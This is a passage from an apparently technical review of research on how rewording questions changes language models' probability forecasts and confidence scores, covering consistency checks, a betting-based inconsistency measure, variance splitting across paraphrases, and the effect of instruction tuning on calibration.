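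Restating the question did not reliably help. The model didn't always arrive at the same standard form, and Fluri and colleagues suspect that the extra instructions also confused it. Most of the differences for GPT-4 amount to only a few questions out of 104 and could be due to chance. As intended, the prompt about opposites cut GPT-4's large negation errors from 10.9% to 2.9% at temperature 0, but it did not bring a similar improvement on paraphrases.

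Averages over arbitrary paraphrases can also understate the effect of a carefully chosen one. In a separate experiment, Fluri and colleagues tested a classifier that reads the facts of a legal case and estimates the likelihood of a human rights violation. When they paraphrased a randomly chosen fact, the decision changed only when the estimate was already close to 50%. Paraphrasing the fact to which the classifier gave the most weight reversed half of its "no violation" decisions and 7% of its "violation" decisions. The classifier is a small model trained for one task, so these rates are weak evidence about chatbots, but the forecasting test did not include a comparable search for damaging paraphrases.

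### Whether the paraphrases ask the same thing

Some of the gaps may be correct because the paraphrases describe different events. Fluri and colleagues concede that they may have missed such cases, and even the pair they use to illustrate the test may be one. The first version is "Will the share of Cavendish bananas in global exports fall below 50% by 2035?" and the second is "Before 2035, will the Cavendish's contribution to worldwide banana exports drop under 50%?"

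"Before 2035" ends on the last day of 2034. "By 2035" can mean the same, but many people would take it to include some or all of 2035. A careful forecaster could therefore give the first version a slightly higher probability. The difference should be small, though. Suppose that the event is equally likely to occur in each year that it hasn't yet occurred, and that the shorter period is 12 years. If the probability for 12 years is 0.30, the probability for 13 years is

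$$1 - 0.7^{13/12} \approx 0.32$$

Under this assumption, the extra year adds at most about 0.03, whatever the yearly chance. A gap above 0.2 would require some special reason to expect the change in 2035.

The first version also asks about the Cavendish share of "global exports", while the second specifies banana exports. Read literally, the first question has a trivial answer, because Cavendish bananas make up far less than half of all global exports. Most readers will assume it means banana exports, and a model probably will too. But a model that takes the first version literally should answer it with near-certainty, and its confidence could then differ greatly between the two versions.

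The questions in another set are about whether armed conflict between the United States and China will cause at least 100 deaths before 2050. One paraphrase replaces "deaths" with "casualties", which in military usage includes the wounded, so its probability should be higher. Because the score is the largest gap among four forecasts, one faulty paraphrase can inflate the score for the whole set.

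Faulty paraphrases are still unlikely to explain most of GPT-3.5-turbo's 32 large gaps. Both models answered the same questions, and a real difference in meaning should also change the more capable model's forecasts. If such differences affected GPT-4 at least as often, they can account for no more than about 13 of the 32 gaps. This reasoning doesn't apply to GPT-4's own large gaps, more than a third of which could come from five flawed sets among the 104.

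Later tests attach detailed resolution criteria to each question to define what counts as a "yes", but these can still leave the question ambiguous. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) includes an example titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", whose criteria accept a landing up to December 31, 2030, a year after the deadline in the title. A paraphrase could shift a model's attention from one deadline to the other, and the resulting change in its forecast would be partly due to the ambiguity in the question.

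### A measure based on betting

Paleka and colleagues also objected to using the plain difference between two probabilities as the score. A change from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the odds from 1:1 to 3:2. A change from 0.89 to 0.99 is the same size, but it moves the odds from about 8:1 to 99:1 and cuts the implied chance of being wrong from 11% to 1%. They wanted a measure that treats the second change as more serious.

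The idea extends the argument about the trader who buys at one wording's price and sells at the other's. If the prices never change, the trader can repeat the trade forever and make unlimited profit, so the profit can't serve as a measure. Paleka and colleagues therefore treat the forecaster as a market maker whose prices move with each trade. A trader who moves the price of a contract from p to r earns log r − log p if the event happens and log(1 − r) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't, using natural logarithms.

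Suppose that the two wordings have forecasts p and q. Since they ask about the same event, the trader moves both prices to a common value r. The total profit is

$$2\log r - \log p - \log q \quad \text{if the event happens}$$

$$2\log(1-r) - \log(1-p) - \log(1-q) \quad \text{if it does not}$$

Raising r increases the first profit and reduces the second. The guaranteed profit is therefore highest where the two are equal, which happens at

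$$r = \frac{\sqrt{pq}}{\sqrt{pq} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}}$$

This is the probability whose log-odds are the average of the log-odds of p and q. Putting r back into either line gives the measure:

$$V(p,q) = -2\log\left(\sqrt{pq} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}\right)$$

For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the two square roots are √0.30 ≈ 0.5477 and √0.20 ≈ 0.4472. They add up to 0.9949, and −2 log 0.9949 is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues set as the failure threshold. For 0.89 and 0.99, the square roots are √0.8811 ≈ 0.9387 and √0.0011 ≈ 0.0332, and the result is about 0.06. This is more than five times as high, although both pairs differ by 0.10.

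| Two forecasts | Gap | Common price r | Betting measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.010 |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.041 |
| 0.96 and 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 and 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.057 |

A pair fails with a gap of about 0.10 in the middle of the scale, but a gap of 0.03 is enough near certainty. The stricter threshold helps with risks where the difference between 1% and 4% matters. However, a model that rounds to the nearest 5% can fail because of rounding alone. Forecasts of 0.95 and exactly 1 get a measure of 0.05, although the model may have been undecided between two neighbouring round numbers.

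When two forecasts are equally far above and below 0.5 and differ by d, the formula reduces to −log(1 − d²), or roughly d² for small gaps. Any gap of 0.2, the limit that Fluri and colleagues used, therefore has a betting measure of at least 0.04. The two studies' failure rates are not comparable because many pairs that fail the later test would have passed the earlier one.

### Reasoning and repeat noise

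Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters on pairs made up of a question and its paraphrase. The questions in 200 pairs came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a model generated those in another 300 from news articles. All the events were due to be settled in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o paraphrased each question, including its resolution criteria, and another model call checked that the paraphrase matched the original.

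OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 56% of the paraphrase checks on the first dataset and 53% on the second. Its average betting measures were 0.07 and 0.06. If every pair of forecasts were centred on 0.5 and scored exactly the average, the two probabilities in each pair would differ by about 0.26 on the first dataset and about 0.24 on the second.

These figures include repeat noise. Paleka and colleagues report no control with identical questions, and they compared single forecasts, not medians of several replies. Their second measure makes some allowance for noise by dividing the gap by the variation expected if the forecaster had simulated the future 400 times and counted how often the event happened. At a probability of 0.5, that variation is a standard deviation of 0.025. They chose this noise level to set how strict the checks are and did not estimate it from any model.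 On this measure, o1-mini failed 61% and 56% of the checks.

Actual forecasters can be noisier. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), a forecasting system built on GPT-5.4 answered 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket five times each, and the standard deviation between runs averaged 0.041. If noise of that size were normally distributed, two forecasts near 0.5 would differ by more than 0.1 about 8% of the time without any rewording. Noise alone would produce a 56% failure rate if the standard deviation were about 0.12. That would be a lot of noise, but o1-mini's noise level is unknown, so the share of its failures due to wording is uncertain.

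Paleka and colleagues also ran Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, each with and without a prompt asking for a chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer). These runs could have shown whether model size and reasoning affect how often models fail the paraphrase checks, but the study's tables don't give those results for the Llama models, although the forecasts were released as data. Besides o1-mini, the tables cover GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini failed 27% of the checks on news questions without a chain of thought, and GPT-4o failed 37% with a chain of thought on a separate set of questions about events up to 2028.

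It is unclear whether reasoning makes forecasts less stable. On the news questions, o1-mini failed about twice as often as GPT-4o mini, but the two models differ in their training as well as in whether they reasoned, and GPT-4o answered different questions. Reasoning could plausibly do harm, because a small change in wording can lead the model to begin with a different consideration, and the rest of the chain may follow from it. Longer reasoning could also help if it makes the model cover the same considerations each time. Fluri and colleagues used a chain of thought in every run, so they cannot separate these effects either. The closest controlled test so far used factual questions. Matta and colleagues instructed a small Llama model to reason step by step, which barely changed the spread between wordings.

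### Agreement between wordings and accuracy

If more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, a paraphrase test would be an easy way to evaluate forecasts about distant events. Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's average betting measure with its Brier score. For paraphrases, the correlation was 0.57 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.13 on news questions. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

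Neither correlation is precise. The study lists 15 forecasters and excludes those with a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse than always answering 50%. With 14 forecasters, an approximate 95% interval would run from 0.06 to 0.84 for the first correlation and from −0.43 to 0.62 for the second. These intervals are too narrow because several forecasters share the same underlying model.

General ability may explain part of the relationship, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on college-level MMLU questions, which don't involve forecasting, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 on the first dataset and 0.38 on the second. The paraphrase test was about as informative as MMLU error rates on one dataset and less informative on the other.

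Passing the paraphrase test is also weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster that gives every question the same probability always passes. If that probability is 50%, the forecaster also passes the negation check, which requires the probabilities that an event will and won't happen to add up to one.

Answering 50% to every question fails a check on conditional probabilities. The probability of one event, multiplied by the probability of a second event given the first, must equal the probability of both, but the 50% answers give 0.25 for the product and 0.5 for the probability of both. Scores on this check correlated much more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.92 and 0.71. Doing well on it requires relating different events to one another, which probably takes more knowledge of the world than recognizing the same question twice.

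Paleka and colleagues also tested whether making a model's forecasts consistent would make them more accurate. Their method generates a paraphrase, gets a forecast for each wording, and replaces the original forecast with the common price r. One round doesn't guarantee consistency. If a question, its paraphrase and a paraphrase of that paraphrase get 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the corrected forecasts for the first two are about 0.55 and 0.65. They therefore repeated the procedure on its own results for up to four rounds. The next table shows the results for GPT-4o mini on the news questions, first with paraphrases alone and then with both negations and paraphrases.

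| Rounds | Paraphrase checks failed (paraphrases only) | Brier score | Paraphrase checks failed (negations and paraphrases) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.185 | 27% | 0.185 |
| 1 | 22% | 0.176 | 17% | 0.188 |
| 2 | 11% | 0.175 | 7% | 0.195 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.174 | 2% | 0.200 |
| 4 | 3% | 0.175 | 2% | 0.202 |

Accuracy improved slightly with paraphrases alone, but almost entirely in the first round, when the failure rate had barely fallen. Later rounds removed most of the remaining disagreement without improving accuracy further. When the procedure also used negations, the forecasts became just as consistent but less accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the procedure does not reliably improve accuracy.

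Simple averaging shows why the benefit is limited. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and let m be the midpoint of forecasts p and q. Then

$$\frac{(p-y)^2 + (q-y)^2}{2} - (m-y)^2 = \frac{(p-q)^2}{4}$$

Averaging the forecasts from two wordings lowers their mean Brier score by a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. For example, suppose two wordings give 0.8 and 0.9 for an event that doesn't happen. Their mean Brier score is 0.725. Replacing both forecasts with 0.85 reduces it only to 0.7225, because both forecasts were much too high.

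The betting measure is never smaller than the squared gap, so with GPT-4o mini's average of 0.013, averaging two wordings should improve the Brier score by at most about 0.003. The first round improved it by 0.009. The larger improvement may be due to chance, or the model may have forecast slightly better from the generated paraphrases than from the original questions.

Averaging can reduce accuracy when one version of the question gets worse forecasts than the other, because it weights both equally. This probably explains why negations made the forecasts worse. Using negations alone also raised the Brier score, from 0.185 to 0.204 after one round.

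### Forecasters in 2026

AI forecasters have improved a lot since these experiments. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters on Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, although it used human forecasts from 2024.

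There appears to be no published test of how these newer systems respond to paraphrased questions. The failure rates from 2023 and 2024 may not hold for them, but their better accuracy doesn't mean the problem is solved.

Related tests suggest that language models still give inconsistent forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 access to web search and asked it about related events, including each event's negation. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to one. The mean squared error of these sums was 0.047, a typical deviation of about 0.22. Paraphrases would probably produce smaller gaps, because a model can misread a negation or answer it the wrong way round.

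A large part of the inconsistency is random variation between runs of the same question. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs for each question, violations of the rules for negations and for sets of mutually exclusive outcomes fell by 42%. Averaging ten independent runs removes 90% of the variance due to noise, so if the violations behave like squared errors, noise caused a little under half of the total. The rest remained after averaging, so it must come from how the model treats the different questions.

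Yuan and colleagues' results also support the earlier finding that agreement by itself does little for accuracy. Adjusting the forecasts by the smallest amount that satisfied all the rules improved the Brier score by only 2.8%, less than the 6.6% from averaging ten runs. They got a 9.3% improvement by training a second model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them together. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. Two forecasts can conflict because one was based on polling and the other on party politics. Adjusting only the probabilities ignores that information, but a model that reads both arguments can use it. The same approach might help with paraphrases that lead a forecaster to different evidence, though they did not test this.

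Other recent work bears on the question but does not settle it. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests whether forecasts of stock returns obey the rules of probability, and presents some events individually and others as a labelled list. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* compares how its system phrases the same evidence across five runs. The system might describe one consideration as an "expiration-day 320 strike magnet" or as "pinning at the 320 threshold on expiry". It gives each consideration a likelihood ratio, which states how much more probable the evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no. With GPT-5.4, equivalent considerations pointed in the same direction 86% of the time. The remaining 14% are a concern because rewording evidence should not change whether it counts for or against an event.

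## Answers sampled across several paraphrases

By sampling several answers to each of several paraphrases, researchers can separate the effect of wording from the variation between repeated answers to the same wording. They can also pool the answers into one confidence score. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does both. It uses GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which are several generations old, so its figures may not carry over to current models, but the method works with any model that produces text.

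### Splitting the variance

Cox and colleagues used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and Natural Questions, which consists of queries that people typed into Google. They first generated several paraphrases of each question. For "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?", one paraphrase was "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They then sampled the same number of answers to each paraphrase and converted every answer into an embedding, a list of coordinates that places answers with similar meanings close together. Finally, they added up the variance of the embeddings over all the coordinates and split it into two parts:

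$$V_{\text{total}} = V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}$$

The within part is the average variance among answers to the same paraphrase, which comes from random sampling. The between part is the variance among the average embeddings for each paraphrase.

Suppose a model answers two paraphrases of the Australian question six times each. It answers Canberra all six times for the first paraphrase, but Canberra three times and Sydney three times for the second. If the embedding puts Canberra at 1 and Sydney at 0 on a single axis, the variance is 0 for the first paraphrase and 0.25 for the second, so the average within-paraphrase variance is 0.125. The mean answers are 1 and 0.5, so the between-paraphrase variance is 0.0625. The total variance is 0.1875, a third of which is between paraphrases.

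Cox and colleagues use the total variance as an uncertainty score, so a question with widely scattered answers gets low confidence. The score isn't a probability, so ECE can't be computed from it. They call the AUROC of these scores "calibration", although AUROC measures discrimination.

### What paraphrases add to a fixed number of samples

Drawing more samples takes more compute, so Cox and colleagues kept the total number of samples fixed and divided them among different numbers of paraphrases. The table gives the AUROC when all samples came from one wording and when they came from six.

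| Model | Samples | TriviaQA, one wording | TriviaQA, six wordings | Natural Questions, one wording | Natural Questions, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6 | 0.790 | 0.849 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 0.835 | 0.864 | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 12 | 0.792 | 0.836 | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 base | 12 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.778 | 0.779 |

Sampling answers across several paraphrases helped GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained further from Llama 2 to act as an assistant. The base Llama 2 model gained at most 0.006, about as much as its results varied between repeated runs. Most of the benefit came from the first few paraphrases. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 had already reached 0.829 with three answers to each of two paraphrases. One answer to each of six paraphrases also did slightly better than twelve answers to one wording, although generating the paraphrases takes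 extra work.

Sampling across paraphrases also improves semantic entropy, an uncertainty measure that doesn't rely on embeddings. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. With six samples from GPT-3.5, its AUROC rose from 0.756 to 0.803 on TriviaQA and from 0.602 to 0.620 on Natural Questions.

The likely reason is that repeated sampling misses errors that depend on the wording. If one phrasing leads a model to the same wrong answer every time, the samples all agree and the model looks certain. A second phrasing may lead it to a different answer and reveal the problem.

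Faulty paraphrases could explain part of the gain, though. The one-wording baseline used a randomly chosen paraphrase, not the original question. If that paraphrase changed the meaning, the samples could all agree on the answer to a different question, and the model would look confidently wrong. Repeatedly sampling the original question avoids this risk. But faulty paraphrases should have hurt the base model's baseline too, and the base model gained almost nothing from spreading samples across paraphrases, so they are probably not the main cause.

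A higher temperature also makes answers more varied. In a separate test with GPT-3.5, paraphrasing and a higher temperature both improved AUROC, but only the higher temperature lowered accuracy. Paraphrasing also did better than adding meaningless tokens to the question or changing the system message, a general instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant".

### Is the chat model more sensitive to wording?

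Cox and colleagues also computed the share of the variance that lies between paraphrases:

$$\rho = \frac{V_{\text{between}} + \varepsilon}{V_{\text{total}} + 2\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.0001$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The share was higher for Llama 2 Chat than for the base model in every comparison. The researchers conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to wording and suggest that training after the base stage may make a model overfit to particular phrasings.

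To interpret the share, we need to know its value when wording has no effect. It isn't zero, because the averages of a few random answers differ by chance. Let n_p be the number of paraphrases, n_s the number of answers to each, and σ² the variance of a single answer. If wording has no effect, the expected values are

$$E[V_{\text{between}}] = \frac{n_p - 1}{n_p n_s}\,\sigma^2, \qquad E[V_{\text{total}}] = \frac{n_p n_s - 1}{n_p n_s}\,\sigma^2$$

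and the expected share, ignoring ε, is

$$\frac{n_p - 1}{n_p n_s - 1}$$

Shuffling the answers gives the same result. If we randomly split the nine "Canberra" and three "Sydney" answers from the earlier example into two groups of six, the average share is 1/11, or 9%. Cox and colleagues use a simpler baseline of 1/n_s, which the exact value approaches as the number of paraphrases grows. With two paraphrases, their baseline is nearly twice the exact value.

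In the next table, the "no effect" column is calculated from the paper's formula, and the other columns are figures that Cox and colleagues report.

| Paraphrases × answers | No effect (calculated) | Baseline in the paper | Base, TriviaQA | Chat, TriviaQA | Base, Natural Questions | Chat, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 9% | 16.7% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 25.5% | 32.1% |
| 3 × 4 | 18% | 25.0% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
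| 4 × 3 | 27% | 33.3% | 44.2% | 46.3% | 40.3% | 43.9% |
| 6 × 2 | 45% | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.5% | 53.4% | 54.6% |

All the reported shares exceed both baselines, but this doesn't yet prove that wording matters. If all twelve answers to a question are identical, both variances are zero and the formula gives ε/(2ε), or 0.5. The average therefore counts these questions as if half their uncertainty came from wording.

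With six answers to each of two paraphrases, this rule alone could produce the reported figures. If wording had no effect and 61% of the TriviaQA questions got identical answers, the average share would be 0.61 × 0.5 + 0.39 × 0.09, or about 34%, which is the base model's figure. To reach the chat model's 38%, 71% of the questions would need to get identical answers. A model with less varied answers can therefore get a higher share without being more sensitive to wording.

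The setting with six paraphrases of two answers gives clearer evidence. If wording had no effect, the average would be between 45% (if no questions had identical answers) and 50% (if all did). All four reported shares are between 52.8% and 54.6%, so wording affects both models. The 0.5 rule can't explain the chat model's higher share here either, because more questions with identical answers would lower an average that is above 50%.

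However, the chat model's share could be higher because its answers to any one wording vary less. If two models both have a true between variance of 0.05, but the within variance is 0.15 for one and 0.05 for the other, wording accounts for 25% of the first model's variance and 50% of the second's. Cox and colleagues tabulate the shares but not the two variances, so their results show that wording causes a larger share of the chat model's variation but don't establish that it changes the chat model's answers more.

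The shares also overstate how much wording matters. Chance alone would give a share of 45% in the last setting, so the 54% there doesn't mean that wording causes more than half of the variation. After allowing for chance, the shares in that row correspond to roughly 15% to 18% of the variance. The figure would be higher if many questions had identical answers, because those questions lower the average.

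### How instruction tuning changes calibration

Some evidence supports the objection about less varied answers. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured the entropy of the option probabilities, scaled from 0 (certainty) to 1 (all options equally likely). Tuning lowered the entropy in all nine comparisons, for example from 0.430 to 0.131 for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU. They also sampled five explanations for each answer, and these were more alike after tuning.

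Tuning also worsened the calibration of the token probabilities in all nine comparisons. On MMLU, ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.213 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.012 to 0.223 for Mistral-7B, although accuracy barely changed. The rise for Llama-3.1-8B was smaller, from 0.005 to 0.059.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked whether the training itself causes this or only its chat format. Tuned models normally receive text with markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. The researchers tested each tuned model both with these markers and with the plain prompt they gave the base model. The table shows the ECE on MMLU, computed over the probabilities of all four options.

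| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The training raised ECE by 0.131 on average, and the chat format added another 0.027. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with the training and 1.1 with the format. In each family, the larger model lost less calibration than the smaller one.

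In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question and used the share of answers with the most common meaning as the confidence score. Nearly all base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered without a chain of thought, and size had no clear effect. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

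They attribute the base models' calibration to their training. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions for which 70% of its samples agree. It could predict its training text better by lowering the probability of its favoured answer on those questions, so training should remove the error if the model can recognize such questions before it starts to answer. Training that rewards preferred answers doesn't penalize this kind of error in the same way.

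Researchers disagree about which stage of tuning worsens calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained to imitate example answers, and one trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. But *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that imitation training alone can seriously worsen calibration. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the example's token to all the others, reduced the error.

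*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a related test, which asked models to produce random answers in stated proportions. The OLMo-2 models' answers moved further from those proportions after each stage of tuning. Tuning had the same effect on a later Mistral model whose published description mentions only imitation training. This suggests that imitation can also distort how a model spreads its answers, although the test does not measure calibration.

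These results help explain why paraphrases added so little for the Llama 2 base model, although they don't measure the effect of rewording. If the spread of answers to one wording already reflects the model's uncertainty, a second wording adds less information.

### Why averaging can improve ranking and harm calibration

Pooling equal numbers of answers from two wordings gives each answer the average of its two sampled-confidence scores. In the 100-question example from the section on factual questions, each wording's scores were perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.74, but 60 answers scored 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under the other. Averaging gives those answers a score of 0.7.

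| Average score | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 0% |

The 70 correct and 30 wrong answers form 2,100 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 1,600 pairs and the same score in 500, so the AUROC is 1,850/2,100, or 0.88. ECE, however, rises from 0 to 0.20:

$$0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.6 \times 0.13 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.20$$

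Both changes happen because the two wordings carry different information. An answer that scores 0.9 under both wordings is more likely to be correct than one that scores 0.9 under a single wording, and an answer that scores 0.5 under both is more likely to be wrong than one that scores 0.5 under a single wording. The averages therefore rank the answers better. But an average can't lie outside the two scores it combines, so it is too cautious, staying at 0.9 where accuracy is 100% and at 0.5 where accuracy is zero.

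Averaging two calibrated scores for the same answers produces a score that is miscalibrated to some degree whenever the two differ. For any calibrated score, the Brier score equals a(1 − a) minus the variance of the scores, where a is the overall accuracy. Let D be the mean squared difference between the two scores. The average has a variance D/4 lower than the mean of their variances, so if it were calibrated, its Brier score would be D/4 higher than the mean of the two original Brier scores. But by the formula for averaged forecasts, its Brier score is D/4 lower than that mean, so the average can be calibrated only if D is zero. In the example, D/4 is 0.024 and the Brier score falls from 0.170 to 0.146, whereas a calibrated average would have had 0.194.

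Recalibration can fix this. With enough questions whose answers are known, a developer could learn to convert 0.9 to 1, 0.7 to 0.83 and 0.5 to 0. ECE would return to zero and the AUROC would stay at 0.88.

Real models are often overconfident, and averaging can then improve both measures by lowering the scores. Wang and Zhang (2026) found both outcomes in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, where they combined the stated confidence from five replies to the same question without paraphrasing it. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, Qwen3-4B was about 26% accurate and very overconfident in a single reply. Combining the replies cut ECE from 0.64 to 0.32 and raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.81. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, GPT-5-mini was already well calibrated, and combining its replies raised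 AUROC from 0.68 to 0.73 but worsened ECE from 0.01 to 0.11.

### Earlier methods based on paraphrases

*SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned disagreement between paraphrases into a confidence score before Cox and colleagues split the variance. It compared a model's original answer with its answers to altered prompts and used the average similarity as the score, giving more weight to prompts close to the original. In the paper's example, GPT-3 was asked whether Jay-Z would reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar and wrongly answered "No" with a likelihood of 92%. Two of the four paraphrases changed the answer to "Yes", so the score was 0.5.

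SPUQ reduced ECE by about 50% on average compared with the baselines, and the benefit levelled off at about five altered prompts. But Gao and colleagues also adjusted the temperature and chose the settings with the lowest ECE on 30 sample questions. In their published tuning results for GPT-4, the selected temperature was higher than the original in all five runs. The reduction therefore cannot be attributed to rewording alone, especially as Cox and colleagues found that a higher temperature can reduce accuracy.

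Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, tested four rewording rules that ordinary users could apply by hand, such as replacing words with synonyms or making the question longer. They reworded each multiple-choice question ten times and measured confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. Their main baseline was easy to beat because it gave every answer 100% confidence, so its AUROC was always 0.5.

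Their comparison with repeated sampling of the original question is fairer, and its results are mixed. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rewording raised Mistral-7B's AUROC from 0.60 to between 0.82 and 0.86 but lowered Llama-2-13B's from 0.75 to between 0.67 and 0.74. Accuracy fell for both models, and Mistral's dropped from 75% to between 52% and 64%. Yang and colleagues suspect that some rewordings destroyed the meaning. One of their examples asks which part of the digestive system first changes food chemically, and a longer rewording adds the phrase "enzyme secretion". Two of the wrong options begin with "Enzymes", while the correct one mentions only saliva.

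Paraphrasing doesn't show a consistent advantage in newer models. Wang and Zhang tested SPUQ on two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, using the original question and four rewordings. SPUQ's average AUROC was 0.776, compared with 0.783 for the best method that only resampled the original question. With 500 questions per test, that difference is too small to matter. SPUQ had the highest AUROC of the eleven sampling methods for GPT-5-mini on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but one of the lowest for Qwen3-4B on CoQA. The methods also differ in how they compare answers, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrasing, unlike the fixed-sample test by Cox and colleagues.

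### Prediction sets that take paraphrases into account

Xin and colleagues use paraphrases to stabilize conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of answers with a target chance of including the right one. They train a small classifier on the language model's activations for both original and paraphrased questions. For each new question, they generate further paraphrases, average the classifier's probabilities for each option, and apply a cutoff to decide which options to include. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over five benchmarks, with a coverage target of 90%. They set the cutoff on original questions and tested on reworded ones.

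| Source of the probabilities | Wordings averaged | Coverage | Options per set | Options changed by rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1 | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Language model | 6 | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Classifier trained on originals | 1 | 89.6% | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| Classifier trained on paraphrases too | 1 | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| Classifier trained on paraphrases too | 6 | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

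The classifier accounts for most of the improvement, even when it has never been given a paraphrase. This is expected because Xin and colleagues trained it on about 4,000 labelled questions from each benchmark. On a summarization benchmark, it chose the right option 94.4% of the time, compared with 59.7% for the language model's own probabilities. The sets are therefore smaller partly because the classifier is better at answering a familiar kind of question, and training it requires labels that many applications don't have. With the classifier fixed, averaging over six wordings reduced the changes to the sets by a further 16%.

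Averaging the language model's own probabilities instead made the sets change more when a question was reworded, and the sets contained the right answer less often than the target rate. One possible reason is that the test paraphrases were made from questions that had already been reworded, so they could differ more from the originals than the paraphrases used to set the cutoff.

Xin and colleagues prove that the method meets its coverage target when only the test questions are reworded, provided that paraphrasing a paraphrase yields the same mix of wordings as paraphrasing the original. A generator that drifts, making each version slightly longer or more formal, would violate this condition. In another test, however, coverage stayed close to the target. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, raw probabilities had given 86.5% coverage when the test questions were reworded, while the full method reached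 90.0% with sets of about the same size.

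## Instructions reworded while the question stays fixed

Paraphrasing a question can change what it asks. Rewording only the instruction around the question avoids this problem, so it tests more cleanly whether confidence depends on phrasing. Xia and colleagues ran this test with ten confidence estimators on ten open-weight models of 7 to 123 billion parameters and on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could compute only five of the estimators for GPT-4o, because the others need internal data that OpenAI doesn't release. The questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and the science question set SciQ.

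Each question appeared under ten instructions. Half began with "Answer the question" and half with a form of "Provide an answer". All ten asked for a short answer, using phrases such as "give ONLY the answer" or "with minimal words". The models always output the most probable token, so random sampling could not affect the scores.

### What the design leaves out

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares confidence scores only across instructions that led to equivalent answers. This is rare in the field, and the paper notes that studies that change the prompt usually change the answer as well.

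This filter kept between 64% and 88% of the prompts. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" after seven instructions and "Sydney" after three. Comparing only the Canberra answers leaves out the other three scores, although a user could have received any of the ten. The discarded cases probably come mostly from questions on which the model is unsure, where scores can vary most. The results therefore show how much confidence changes when the answer stays the same, and they probably understate the variation that users would see.

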